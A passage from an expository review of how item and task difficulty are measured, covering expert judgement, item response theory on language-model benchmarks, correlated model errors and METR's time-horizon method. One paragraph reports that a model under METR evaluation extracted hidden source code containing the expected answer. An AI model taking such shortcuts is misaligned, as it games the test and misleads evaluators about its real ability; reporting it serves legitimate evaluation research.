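Defenders of human judgment reply that judges have been given the wrong task. Saying which of two items is harder may be easier than saying that 43% of candidates will solve one of them. In *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) accept that earlier studies had mostly disappointing results when judges rated items one at a time, but argue that judges are more accurate when they compare items. In their study, individual judges ranked sets of seven questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. The median correlation between a judge's ranking and the real difficulties was about 0.8.

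Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining*, is much less optimistic. He used experts' comparisons of items from six mathematics papers for the GCSE, an exam that English pupils take at about 16. A statistical model had combined the comparisons into one scale of perceived difficulty. Over 5,000 candidates had sat each paper, and Benton measured each item's real difficulty by the average share of its marks that they earned. The correlations between perceived and real difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in absolute value.

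For comparison, Benton calculated how well the answers of a few randomly chosen candidates would have predicted the same difficulties. In most cases, the experts' pooled comparisons predicted them about as well as one candidate's answers. The answers of five candidates were almost certain to predict them better than the experts did.

Benton also shows why a high correlation can mislead. Adding a few trivial sums to an exam would raise the correlation, because any judge can see that they are easy, but the judges would be no better at judging the other items. He therefore calculated the typical error of predictions based on the judges' rankings. This error was 18.9 percentage points for the SAT questions, where the correlation was about 0.8, and 16.9 for a multiple-choice test on road haulage and passenger transport, where the correlation was only 0.18. The SAT predictions were less accurate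 despite the higher correlation because the SAT questions varied far more in difficulty. On the GCSE papers the error was about 20 points, hardly better than the roughly 22 points from predicting the average for every item.

The best evidence for averaged rankings is a study by Lorge and Kruglov (1952), which Benton includes in his comparison. Four judges each ranked 86 arithmetic items, and their average ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the real difficulties. The typical error was 13.7 points, against a spread of 25.1 points among the items, so the judges had learned something useful from reading them. But in a study by Humphry and colleagues (2014), judges who rated reading items with an Angoff procedure did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.80 and a typical error of 15.4 points. The subject and the range of items may therefore matter more than whether judges rank or rate.

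Averaging over judges removes their independent errors but not the ones they share, such as a blind spot. Errors on individual questions also don't reliably cancel out over a whole test. Benton randomly split one GCSE paper into two halves 100 times, and in 28 of the splits, the half that the experts had judged harder was actually easier.

Outside judges are still useful when nobody can try out the items in advance. Language models can also replace the expert judges, as in Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues' *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (2026). But a trial, where possible, is far more accurate. Benton reports that item difficulties from a low-stakes trial of a 2017 mathematics test for English primary schools had a correlation of 0.976 with those from the live exam. Such trials use about a thousand pupils per item.

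### How human and AI errors compare

People and models both adjust their confidence too little when difficulty changes. Across the 16 experiments, people's average confidence varied less than their accuracy. The three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. Part of the statistical critique also applies to models. Qwen3.5-9B failed one task in all 32 attempts, so any error in its predicted chance of success had to be overconfidence, because a probability can't be below zero.

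People and the three models differ most clearly on easy items, where people tend to be underconfident. The models overestimated themselves on both benchmarks, although both may have been too hard to reveal underconfidence.

Researchers can also check a model's rating of a single item more directly than a person's. They can run the model on the same task 32 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and compare its prediction with its success rate. A person remembers the question after the first attempt, so if she is 80% confident in her answer, researchers can compare that figure with only one right or wrong result. Studies of people therefore have to pool results across items or participants, and the choice of items affects how overconfident people appear.

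Correcting experts' misjudgments of difficulty takes a different approach from correcting those of a model that rates its own test. An expert is already an outside judge but lacks evidence of how the candidates perform. Even five of the candidates' answer sheets would begin to provide it.

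## Can difficulty be read from the answers of many test-takers?

Test-takers' answers predict difficulty better than experts do, but a failure rate also depends on who took the test. If half of a beginners' class fails one question and half of an advanced class fails another, the second question is presumably harder, although the failure rates are the same. Item response theory (IRT) is designed to separate the difficulty of items from the ability of the test-takers who attempted them.

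### From a table of answers to a scale

IRT starts from a table with a row for each solver and a column for each item. A cell contains 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and stays empty if the solver never saw the item. The simplest version, called the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each solver an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The solver's chance of answering the item correctly is

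P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A solver whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A solver with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The unit of this scale is the logit, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties at the start, so a computer estimates them together. For any set of trial values, the formula gives the probability of each answer in the table, which is P if the answer was right and 1 − P if it was wrong. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole table, and the best estimates are the values that maximize it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a procedure that adjusts the abilities while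 the item values stay fixed, then adjusts the item values while the abilities stay fixed, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers also have to choose a zero point, such as the average ability.

Suppose every beginner in the first class has an ability of 0 and half of them fail item X, while every advanced student in the second has an ability of 2 and half of them fail item Y. X then has a difficulty of 0 and Y a difficulty of 2. This difference can be recovered from the table if both classes also attempt a third item, Z, which 27% of the beginners and 73% of the advanced students get right. The beginners' results put Z one logit above X in difficulty, and the advanced students' results put Y one logit above Z, so Y is two logits harder than X. Without a shared item, or some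 students who attempted both X and Y, the table could not distinguish a hard item attempted by strong solvers from an easy one attempted by weak solvers.

If every solver attempts every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. When the model is fitted as closely as possible to the results, its predicted chances of success on an item add up to the number of solvers who solved it. Since the same solvers attempted every item, an item that more of them solved must have a lower difficulty. Most AI leaderboards have results for every solver on every item, so Rasch difficulties from a leaderboard are essentially failure rates with different spacing between items.

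The same holds for the solvers. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, report that on one dataset, Rasch abilities ranked the models in exactly the same order as their average scores did. When every model has answered every item, an evaluator who only wants to rank the models gains nothing from the Rasch model.

Two further parameters make the model more flexible. Discrimination, a, measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. (This is different from the discrimination of a confidence score.) A guessing parameter, c, sets a floor for solvers who know nothing, such as 25% on a question with four options. The full formula is

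P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The two-parameter model includes a but sets c to zero. In the three-parameter model, when c is above zero, a solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a more than 50% chance of answering correctly. If c is 25%, the chance is 62.5%.

### Rasch's claim

Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician after whom the one-parameter model is named, claimed that a comparison of two items need not depend on who was tested. The comparison uses only the solvers who get exactly one of the two items right. If the items have difficulties of 0 and 2, a solver with an ability of 1 has a 53% chance of solving only the easier one and a 7% chance of solving only the harder one, a ratio of 7.4 to 1. For a solver with an ability of −1, the chances are 26% and 3.5%, which give the same ratio. Ability cancels out, and the ratio, exp(2) or about 7.4, depends only on the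 gap in difficulty between the items. A weak class and a strong class should therefore give the same estimate of the gap, apart from chance variation.

The result depends on the items having equal discrimination. Suppose item A has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, while item B has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5. A solver with an ability of −1 has a 5% chance of solving A and a 38% chance of solving B. A solver with an ability of 2 has a 95% chance of solving A and a 73% chance of solving B. A is harder for the weaker solver and B is harder for the stronger one, so neither item is harder for everyone.

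Guessing also prevents the cancellation. All the items must draw on the same ability, and each item must have the same difficulty for every solver, which psychometricians call measurement invariance. The answers must also be independent once ability and difficulty are known, so that one solver's success on an item doesn't help predict success for the next solver or on the next item.

Real data meet these conditions only approximately. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three versions of the model to the answers of about 100 language models on translated benchmarks. In most datasets, the three-parameter model fitted best and the Rasch model worst. But estimates of discrimination changed far more between languages than estimates of difficulty. A simple model may therefore estimate difficulty more reliably than a complex one,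 even though its assumptions are less accurate.

### Keeping the tested solver out of the estimate

An evaluator can avoid circularity by estimating item difficulties from other solvers' answers and fixing them before scoring a new solver, so that the new solver's answers can't change them. Suppose two items have fixed difficulties of 0 and 2, and the new solver gets one of them right. Under the Rasch model, the best estimate of its ability is 1, because a solver with that ability is expected to get 0.73 + 0.27 = 1 item right.

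In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018) estimated item difficulty from people's answers, then tested neural networks on the items. They used answers from about 1,000 online workers on whether the second sentence in each of 180 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Another 1,000 people judged the sentiment of 134 sentences from film reviews. The researchers fitted a three-parameter model to each set of answers. They tested three kinds of neural network, trained on anything from 100 examples to the full training set.

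The networks tended to do better on items that were easier for people, and with more training data, their odds of success rose faster on easy items than on hard ones. Lalor and colleagues rightly call this surprising, since items that are easy for people need not be easy for a network. On the hardest film-review sentences, however, two of the three kinds of network got worse with more training data.

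Some of those sentences may have been ambiguous rather than hard. One, officially labeled negative, described a film as "a sleepy afternoon rental" that gets the job done. Lalor and colleagues counted "neutral" answers as positive, so anyone who chose "neutral" for this sentence was marked wrong. The item's estimated difficulty of 1.78 partly reflects that scoring rule.

Later studies use other AI models as the reference population. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated item values for six benchmarks from the answers of 102 language models. They then tested six other models at many points during training. The 102 included no close relatives of these six, because a smaller version of a tested model may fail the same items, and the tested model would then indirectly influence its own scale.

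Fluid Benchmarking also picks the items for each solver as the test proceeds. Under the two-parameter model, an item provides a² × P × (1 − P) units of information about a solver's ability, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the solver's chance of success. For a given discrimination, this is greatest when P is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, an item provides 0.25 units when P is 50% and about 0.05 when P is 95%. After each answer, the program re-estimates the solver's ability and selects the unused item that provides the most information at that level. Strong and weak models therefore take different tests and must be compared by estimated ability instead of raw score, which works provided that the item values hold for both.

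Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same general ability. When they scored ten random items by ordinary accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with IRT reduced the error to 14.1 places, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places. Knowing the items' difficulty and discrimination therefore helps most on short tests, where a few unusually hard or easy items can distort a score.

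The method also keeps most mislabelled items out of the test, though it doesn't correct their difficulty values. When the answer key is wrong, better solvers don't do better on the item, so its discrimination is low and the program rarely selects it. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

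Truong and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 183 models, 22 datasets and over 78,000 questions. They tested the Rasch model on answers withheld from fitting. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the Rasch model had assigned the right one a higher chance of success about 83% of the time. On one dataset, they also estimated the ability of Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out of the calibration. Their estimate approached the full-dataset estimate with fewer questions when they chose the questions adaptively rather than at random. Like Hofmann and colleagues, they need answers to an item before they can place it on the scale. Other researchers try to predict an item's IRT difficulty from its features.

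### Several abilities in one benchmark

A single difficulty value assumes that the items measure a single ability. *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, tests this assumption with a multidimensional version of IRT, in which each solver has several abilities and each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. Suppose one item depends only on ability 1 and another only on ability 2. The second item will be harder than the first for a solver who is strong in ability 1 and weak in ability 2, but easier for a solver with the opposite profile, so no single scale can represent the order of difficulty for both solvers.

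Ai2 fitted the model to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety, with more than 34,000 questions in all. The input did not include which benchmark each question came from or what it was supposed to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning, and both reappeared when Ai2 repeated it.

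The dimensions did not always match the benchmarks. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests that a model should refuse, and harmless ones that test whether it refuses too often. The harmful requests were more closely related to safety and the harmless ones to general reasoning. HarmBench mostly measured safety, but its questions about reproducing copyrighted material were much more weakly related to it. BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to reasoning than to safety, perhaps because a model has to keep track of who did what in each story.

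WMDP poses a more serious problem for a one-dimensional scale. Its questions cover dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and Ai2 counts a refusal or a failure to supply that knowledge as the desired response. Models with stronger general reasoning scored lower. If the scale measured only reasoning, many of these items would need a negative discrimination, but Hofmann and colleagues' formula allows only positive values.

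Two dimensions are probably a minimum. Ai2 deliberately combined reasoning benchmarks with safety benchmarks, so the two largest dimensions unsurprisingly correspond to these categories. A different collection of benchmarks might separate memory from arithmetic. Still, Hofmann and colleagues found that one-dimensional models worked better for their purpose than multidimensional ones when they fitted each benchmark separately. Extra dimensions require more parameters, and a hundred solvers may not provide enough data to estimate them well.

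### Items that are harder for one group

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a more specific failure of measurement invariance, in which an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should test for invariance before interpreting a language model's score on a human test as they would a person's. Without invariance, the same total score may reflect different abilities in a model and a person.

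In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave six chatbots a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. Each chatbot took each test 20 times.

For each item, Zeinfeld and colleagues predicted success from the number of other items a solver got right. They then checked whether knowing that the solver was a chatbot improved the prediction, allowing the difference between chatbots and other solvers to vary with ability. They flagged an item if the improvement was statistically significant and reasonably large. They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam items.

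On the chemistry test, students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%, but the two groups succeeded on different questions. Chatbots had a success rate of 98% on a question about the conservation of matter, compared with 48% for students. On a question about gas volumes, the chatbots scored 37% and the students 78%. Two chemistry experts examined the flagged items and found that the chatbots did relatively well where strict rules applied and students tend to have misconceptions, and relatively badly on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations.

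As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times and repeated the analysis. The method flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged three items in more than 10% of the runs, including one of the ten that had apparently distinguished chatbots from students. All three separated strong students from weak ones poorly, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend excluding such items from the start.

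This check doesn't address the study's main weakness, which is that its 120 test sheets came from only six chatbots. As Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated runs of a model reduce the noise in its answers but don't add new respondents. The check used random groups of different students, so it could not show how often six solvers, counted 20 times each, would trigger a false alarm. Large gaps like the 50 points on the conservation question are unlikely to be accidental for these chatbots, but they may not appear with others. Newer models may also have seen some of the questions in training, as Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

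Dhar and colleagues instead gave the same language models different versions of each item. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school word problems, in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. They then examined whether an item was harder or easier than its English version, after adjusting for the overall difficulty of the language. To put the languages on a common scale, they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, and tested the remaining items for changes in relative difficulty.

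On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed significant DIF. If none of the alignment items had DIF, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, and a shift of 1.14 can lower a model's chance of success from 50% to 24%. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%).

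These are large effects for problems with the same numbers and the same solution. Some may come from poor translations, which change the item itself, and Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected items. They tested only models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger models might show less DIF in languages such as Swahili. The study therefore does not directly compare people with AI, but it shows that an item's difficulty can depend heavily on how its wording matches what the solvers have learned.

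DIF tests also cannot detect a difference in difficulty that is the same for every item. If every item were one logit harder for AI models than for people, the models would appear one logit less able, and no item would stand out. The tests can identify items that depart from the general pattern, but they cannot show that the two groups share the same zero point, so researchers have to assume that at least some items are equally hard for both.

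### Items that everyone or nobody solves

Suppose 100 solvers with an ability of 0 all fail an item. If its difficulty were 3, the chance of this result would be 0.8%, so the item is probably harder than that. At a difficulty of 5 the chance is 51%, and at 10 it is 99.5%. The likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty increases, so there is no best estimate. Likewise, if everyone solves an item, the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty decreases.

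Software can still return a number, because researchers usually build in a prior assumption about which difficulties are plausible, and that assumption then determines the result. Hofmann and colleagues note that, within a benchmark, all items that none of their 102 models solved effectively receive the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would quickly give these items to a new model that is better than all 102, but the scale would not separate the difficult items from the nearly impossible ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item values regularly with answers from newer models.

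Such items are fairly common on hard benchmarks. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that every model answered incorrectly. All 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on six others. Either a very tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key could produce this pattern, and the table of right and wrong answers would look the same in both cases.

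An item that nearly everyone solves has a finite but imprecise difficulty estimate. If 100 independent solvers of the same known ability each have a 50% chance of solving an item, the standard error of its difficulty is 0.2 logits. If they each have a 99% chance, it is about 1 logit, because the estimate depends on one or two failures. A good reference population must therefore include solvers of very different abilities. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that language models standing in for human candidates are too uniform, which compresses the whole scale and makes difficulty estimates unreliable, especially for easy items.

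### Models that fail together

Adding more models helps less than adding independent solvers would, because many models have similar training data or derive from the same original model. Suppose 100 models of equal ability attempt an item, and the average correlation between their results is 0.1. Their failure rate is about as uncertain as that of nine independent solvers. With a complete table of results, a standard error that assumes independence would be too small by a factor of about three.

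*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

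These percentages alone don't show that the models violate IRT's independence assumption. If a question has one tempting wrong option, solvers who have nothing in common will tend to choose it, and IRT records only that they were wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found higher agreement between models from the same company and between models with the same underlying architecture, which a tempting option cannot explain. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so treating them as separate solvers in effect counts one solver twice. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

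More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A reference population of the best current models may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

Researchers can remove models that nearly duplicate one another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a set of 114 models chosen so that no two had a correlation of 0.8 or more between their patterns of right and wrong answers; the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. A sensible cutoff is hard to choose, because even independent solvers will correlate somewhat if they all tend to succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones. Removing duplicates also changes the failure rates, and therefore the difficulties. An item that only one large family of models fails will look easier once that family has a single representative.

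The majority answer of similar models can exaggerate a question's difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among 15 models, those that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. So about nine in ten of the questions that the majority got wrong had a correct answer from at least one model, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses because the questions were multiple-choice.

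## Can working time measure difficulty?

Even one person's working time gives some idea of how hard a task is, while a failure rate means little without many solvers. If a competent programmer needs five minutes for one job and five hours for another, the second is presumably harder. Time also has a natural unit, whereas logits need an arbitrary zero point. An outsider can measure it with a clock, without asking the solver for an opinion. Timing people and then testing an AI model also avoids circularity, because the model's failures can't change the human times.

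### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has done the most to develop this idea. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated 170 tasks by how long they take people to complete. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A person takes three seconds to pick out a certain type of file from four names, 56 minutes to convert data from one format to another, and eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

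Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. On most of the longer tasks, outside contractors worked in the same computer environment as the AI models, while METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the tasks that take less than a minute, using an app with more precise timing. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

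A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If three people take 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 20 × 60 × 180, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average is 87 minutes, because the slowest person affects it more. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer overall. Where nobody had supplied a usable time, researchers estimated one. Seven research tasks instead had a fixed length of eight hours, and a model passed if it matched the average score that people reached in about that time.

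Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the two-parameter IRT model, but the logarithm of human time replaces an estimated difficulty, and each model has its own slope. P is 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work.

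If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), so a model with a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes has a 60/300 = 20% chance of success on a task that takes people 240 minutes. On a 15-minute task its chance is 60/75 = 80%, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A sixfold gap implies a β of about 0.77 and a 25% chance on the 240-minute task.

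That figure is an average for tasks of this length, and individual tasks can differ greatly from it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human working time hardly distinguishes these tasks, although their difficulty for GPT-5 varies widely.

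The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates over the whole suite. But the tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and such a wide range raises the correlation, just as adding a few trivial sums would in the exams that Benton studied.

### The longest tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. METR soon needed longer tasks, so *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The top of the scale therefore depends mostly on expert judgment, which measured times were supposed to replace.

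Changing the tasks also changed the horizons of models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new suite and to random variation between runs.

The measured times are noisy too. *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (METR, 2026) estimates the size of this noise using tasks that several people had finished. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the task's true length. Experts' estimates were not much worse, with 80% within a factor of four. A task that one person finished in eight hours might therefore have a true length between just under three hours and 24 hours.

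These errors inflate the horizons of the best models instead of canceling out, because the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those whose ratings are too high. METR's rough correction would reduce the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs longer tasks that the model mostly fails. METR's suite had no task over 30 hours, and the best models failed relatively few of its tasks. The upper end of the curve relating success rate to task length therefore depended heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

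When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changes could only improve its record. Without failures on very short tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model's time horizon.

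The shape of the curve also caused problems on shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet had a horizon of only 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, and these failures lowered the whole curve. There were only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so a few awkward ones could have this effect.

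Human time also stops being a good measure of difficulty if a model finds a shortcut. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The task's rated length is the time people need to solve it, which indicates little about how hard it is to find the answer in a file.

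In November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on which models did worse than on coding. For example, METR employees judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Longer tasks extend the scale, but they don't make up for the shortage of measured times where their lengths are also estimates.

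### Contractors and maintainers

The time a task takes also depends on what a person already knows. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took on real problems from one of METR's code repositories, and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Three problems took maintainers five minutes each and contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113.

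Both groups worked on the same problems, except for one contractor who had a slightly different version, so most of the extra time must come from the contractors' lack of context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer may recognise an error from a previous bug and know which file to open. A contractor first has to learn how the project works, and using working time as the measure counts this learning as difficulty. The contractors could find much of this context in the code, so it was not strictly missing, but finding it took time.

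Missing context can also hide differences between tasks. The fourth problem took the maintainers four times as long as each of the others, but it took the contractors at most 1.6 times as long. If a contractor needs about an hour to learn the code whatever the problem, five minutes of work and 20 minutes of work will have similar total times. But this comparison covers only four problems, and the contractor's solution to the fourth still needed changes before the maintainers could use it.

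Contractors' times nevertheless predicted the models' results better. One of the five-minute problems required simple comments in ten files, and three models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. This would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. However, contractors struggled because they often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble working within a large body of code. Contractors' times may therefore be less predictive for other kinds of work, or for models that handle large projects better.

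Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. If everyone in the sample worked twice as fast as typical professionals, every task's length and every model's horizon would be halved, but the order of the tasks and the rate of progress would stay the same. The bias is a bigger problem if it differs between short and long tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found such a case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its time labels are estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes, but their times on two longer problems agreed with the labels. If the labels understate the time needed only for short problems, they lower the horizons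 of weak models and make progress look faster. Measured with these labels, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks.

### Reading, typing and giving up

Much of the time a person spends on a task may have little to do with its difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of their recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore involve three minutes of work or seven.

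Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch may be partly due to reading time, which would flatten the line if it varied between short tasks regardless of how hard the work is.

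Typing time also distorts the scale. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 50 minutes to copy out 2,000 words, which takes almost no thought and which a language model can do quickly. METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. But this rule doesn't exclude the time spent on slow manual work within a single task.

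Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose ten people try a task, and four finish it in an hour while six give up after three hours. METR's method rates it as a one-hour task, although most people couldn't do it in three. This matters most for long tasks, because people failed many of them more than half the time. Survival analysis, a statistical method, would instead treat each of the six failures as evidence that the task takes more than three hours.

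Kwa and colleagues left failures out because some people quit when they were bored or lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme rewarded them for moving on to tasks where they expected to earn more. With failures counted, the contractors' own time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low. A measure that counted every failure would therefore partly reflect patience and pay as well as difficulty. Leaving out all failures, however, makes long tasks look too short. Noisy ratings have the opposite effect, making the longest tasks look too long, but nobody has shown that the two biases are equal in size.

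### Slow for people, easy for machines

Even a perfect measurement of human working time may be a poor indicator of difficulty for a machine. For instance, Wang and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles took people a relatively long time but were easy for every model.

Tasks that take people the same time can also differ in difficulty for a model. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. According to METR's later summary, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 60-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds in visual computer use.

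Even within one occupation, success rates differ widely by kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By kind of work, success ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of this 54-point gap, but it is much larger than the 11-point gap between the two time bands.

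Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" real work, such as a changing environment or a limited resource, to try to identify sources of difficulty that working time misses. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. This probably overstates the general effect of messiness, since they chose features that they expected to matter to models. Still, it suggests that two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty for models. METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for that difficulty.

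### Minimum viewing time

For simple images, working time is a poor measure of difficulty because people spend much of it choosing and entering an answer. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How Hard Are Computer Vision Datasets?*, therefore controlled how long people could look. They showed an image for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then asked the viewer to identify the object. They measured an image's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which people recognise the object.

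Mayo and colleagues collected over 200,000 such trials on images from two widely used collections, ImageNet and ObjectNet. Both contained too few hard images, and images that people find easy accounted for nearly 90% of models' performance on them. The models' accuracy fell steeply as minimum viewing time increased. Larger models improved mainly on the easy images, and models trained on both images and text came closest to the human pattern.

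This is good evidence that viewing time captures something machines also find difficult, because the definition uses no results from models. The method also avoids several problems with METR's clock, since it excludes time spent answering, counts failed attempts, and doesn't require viewers to learn how a project works before they start. People's accuracy remained stable on hard images when they had enough time, but this is partly because an image has a minimum viewing time only if people eventually recognise it. If they still can't after ten seconds, the image has no measured difficulty, and neither does a programming task that nobody finishes.

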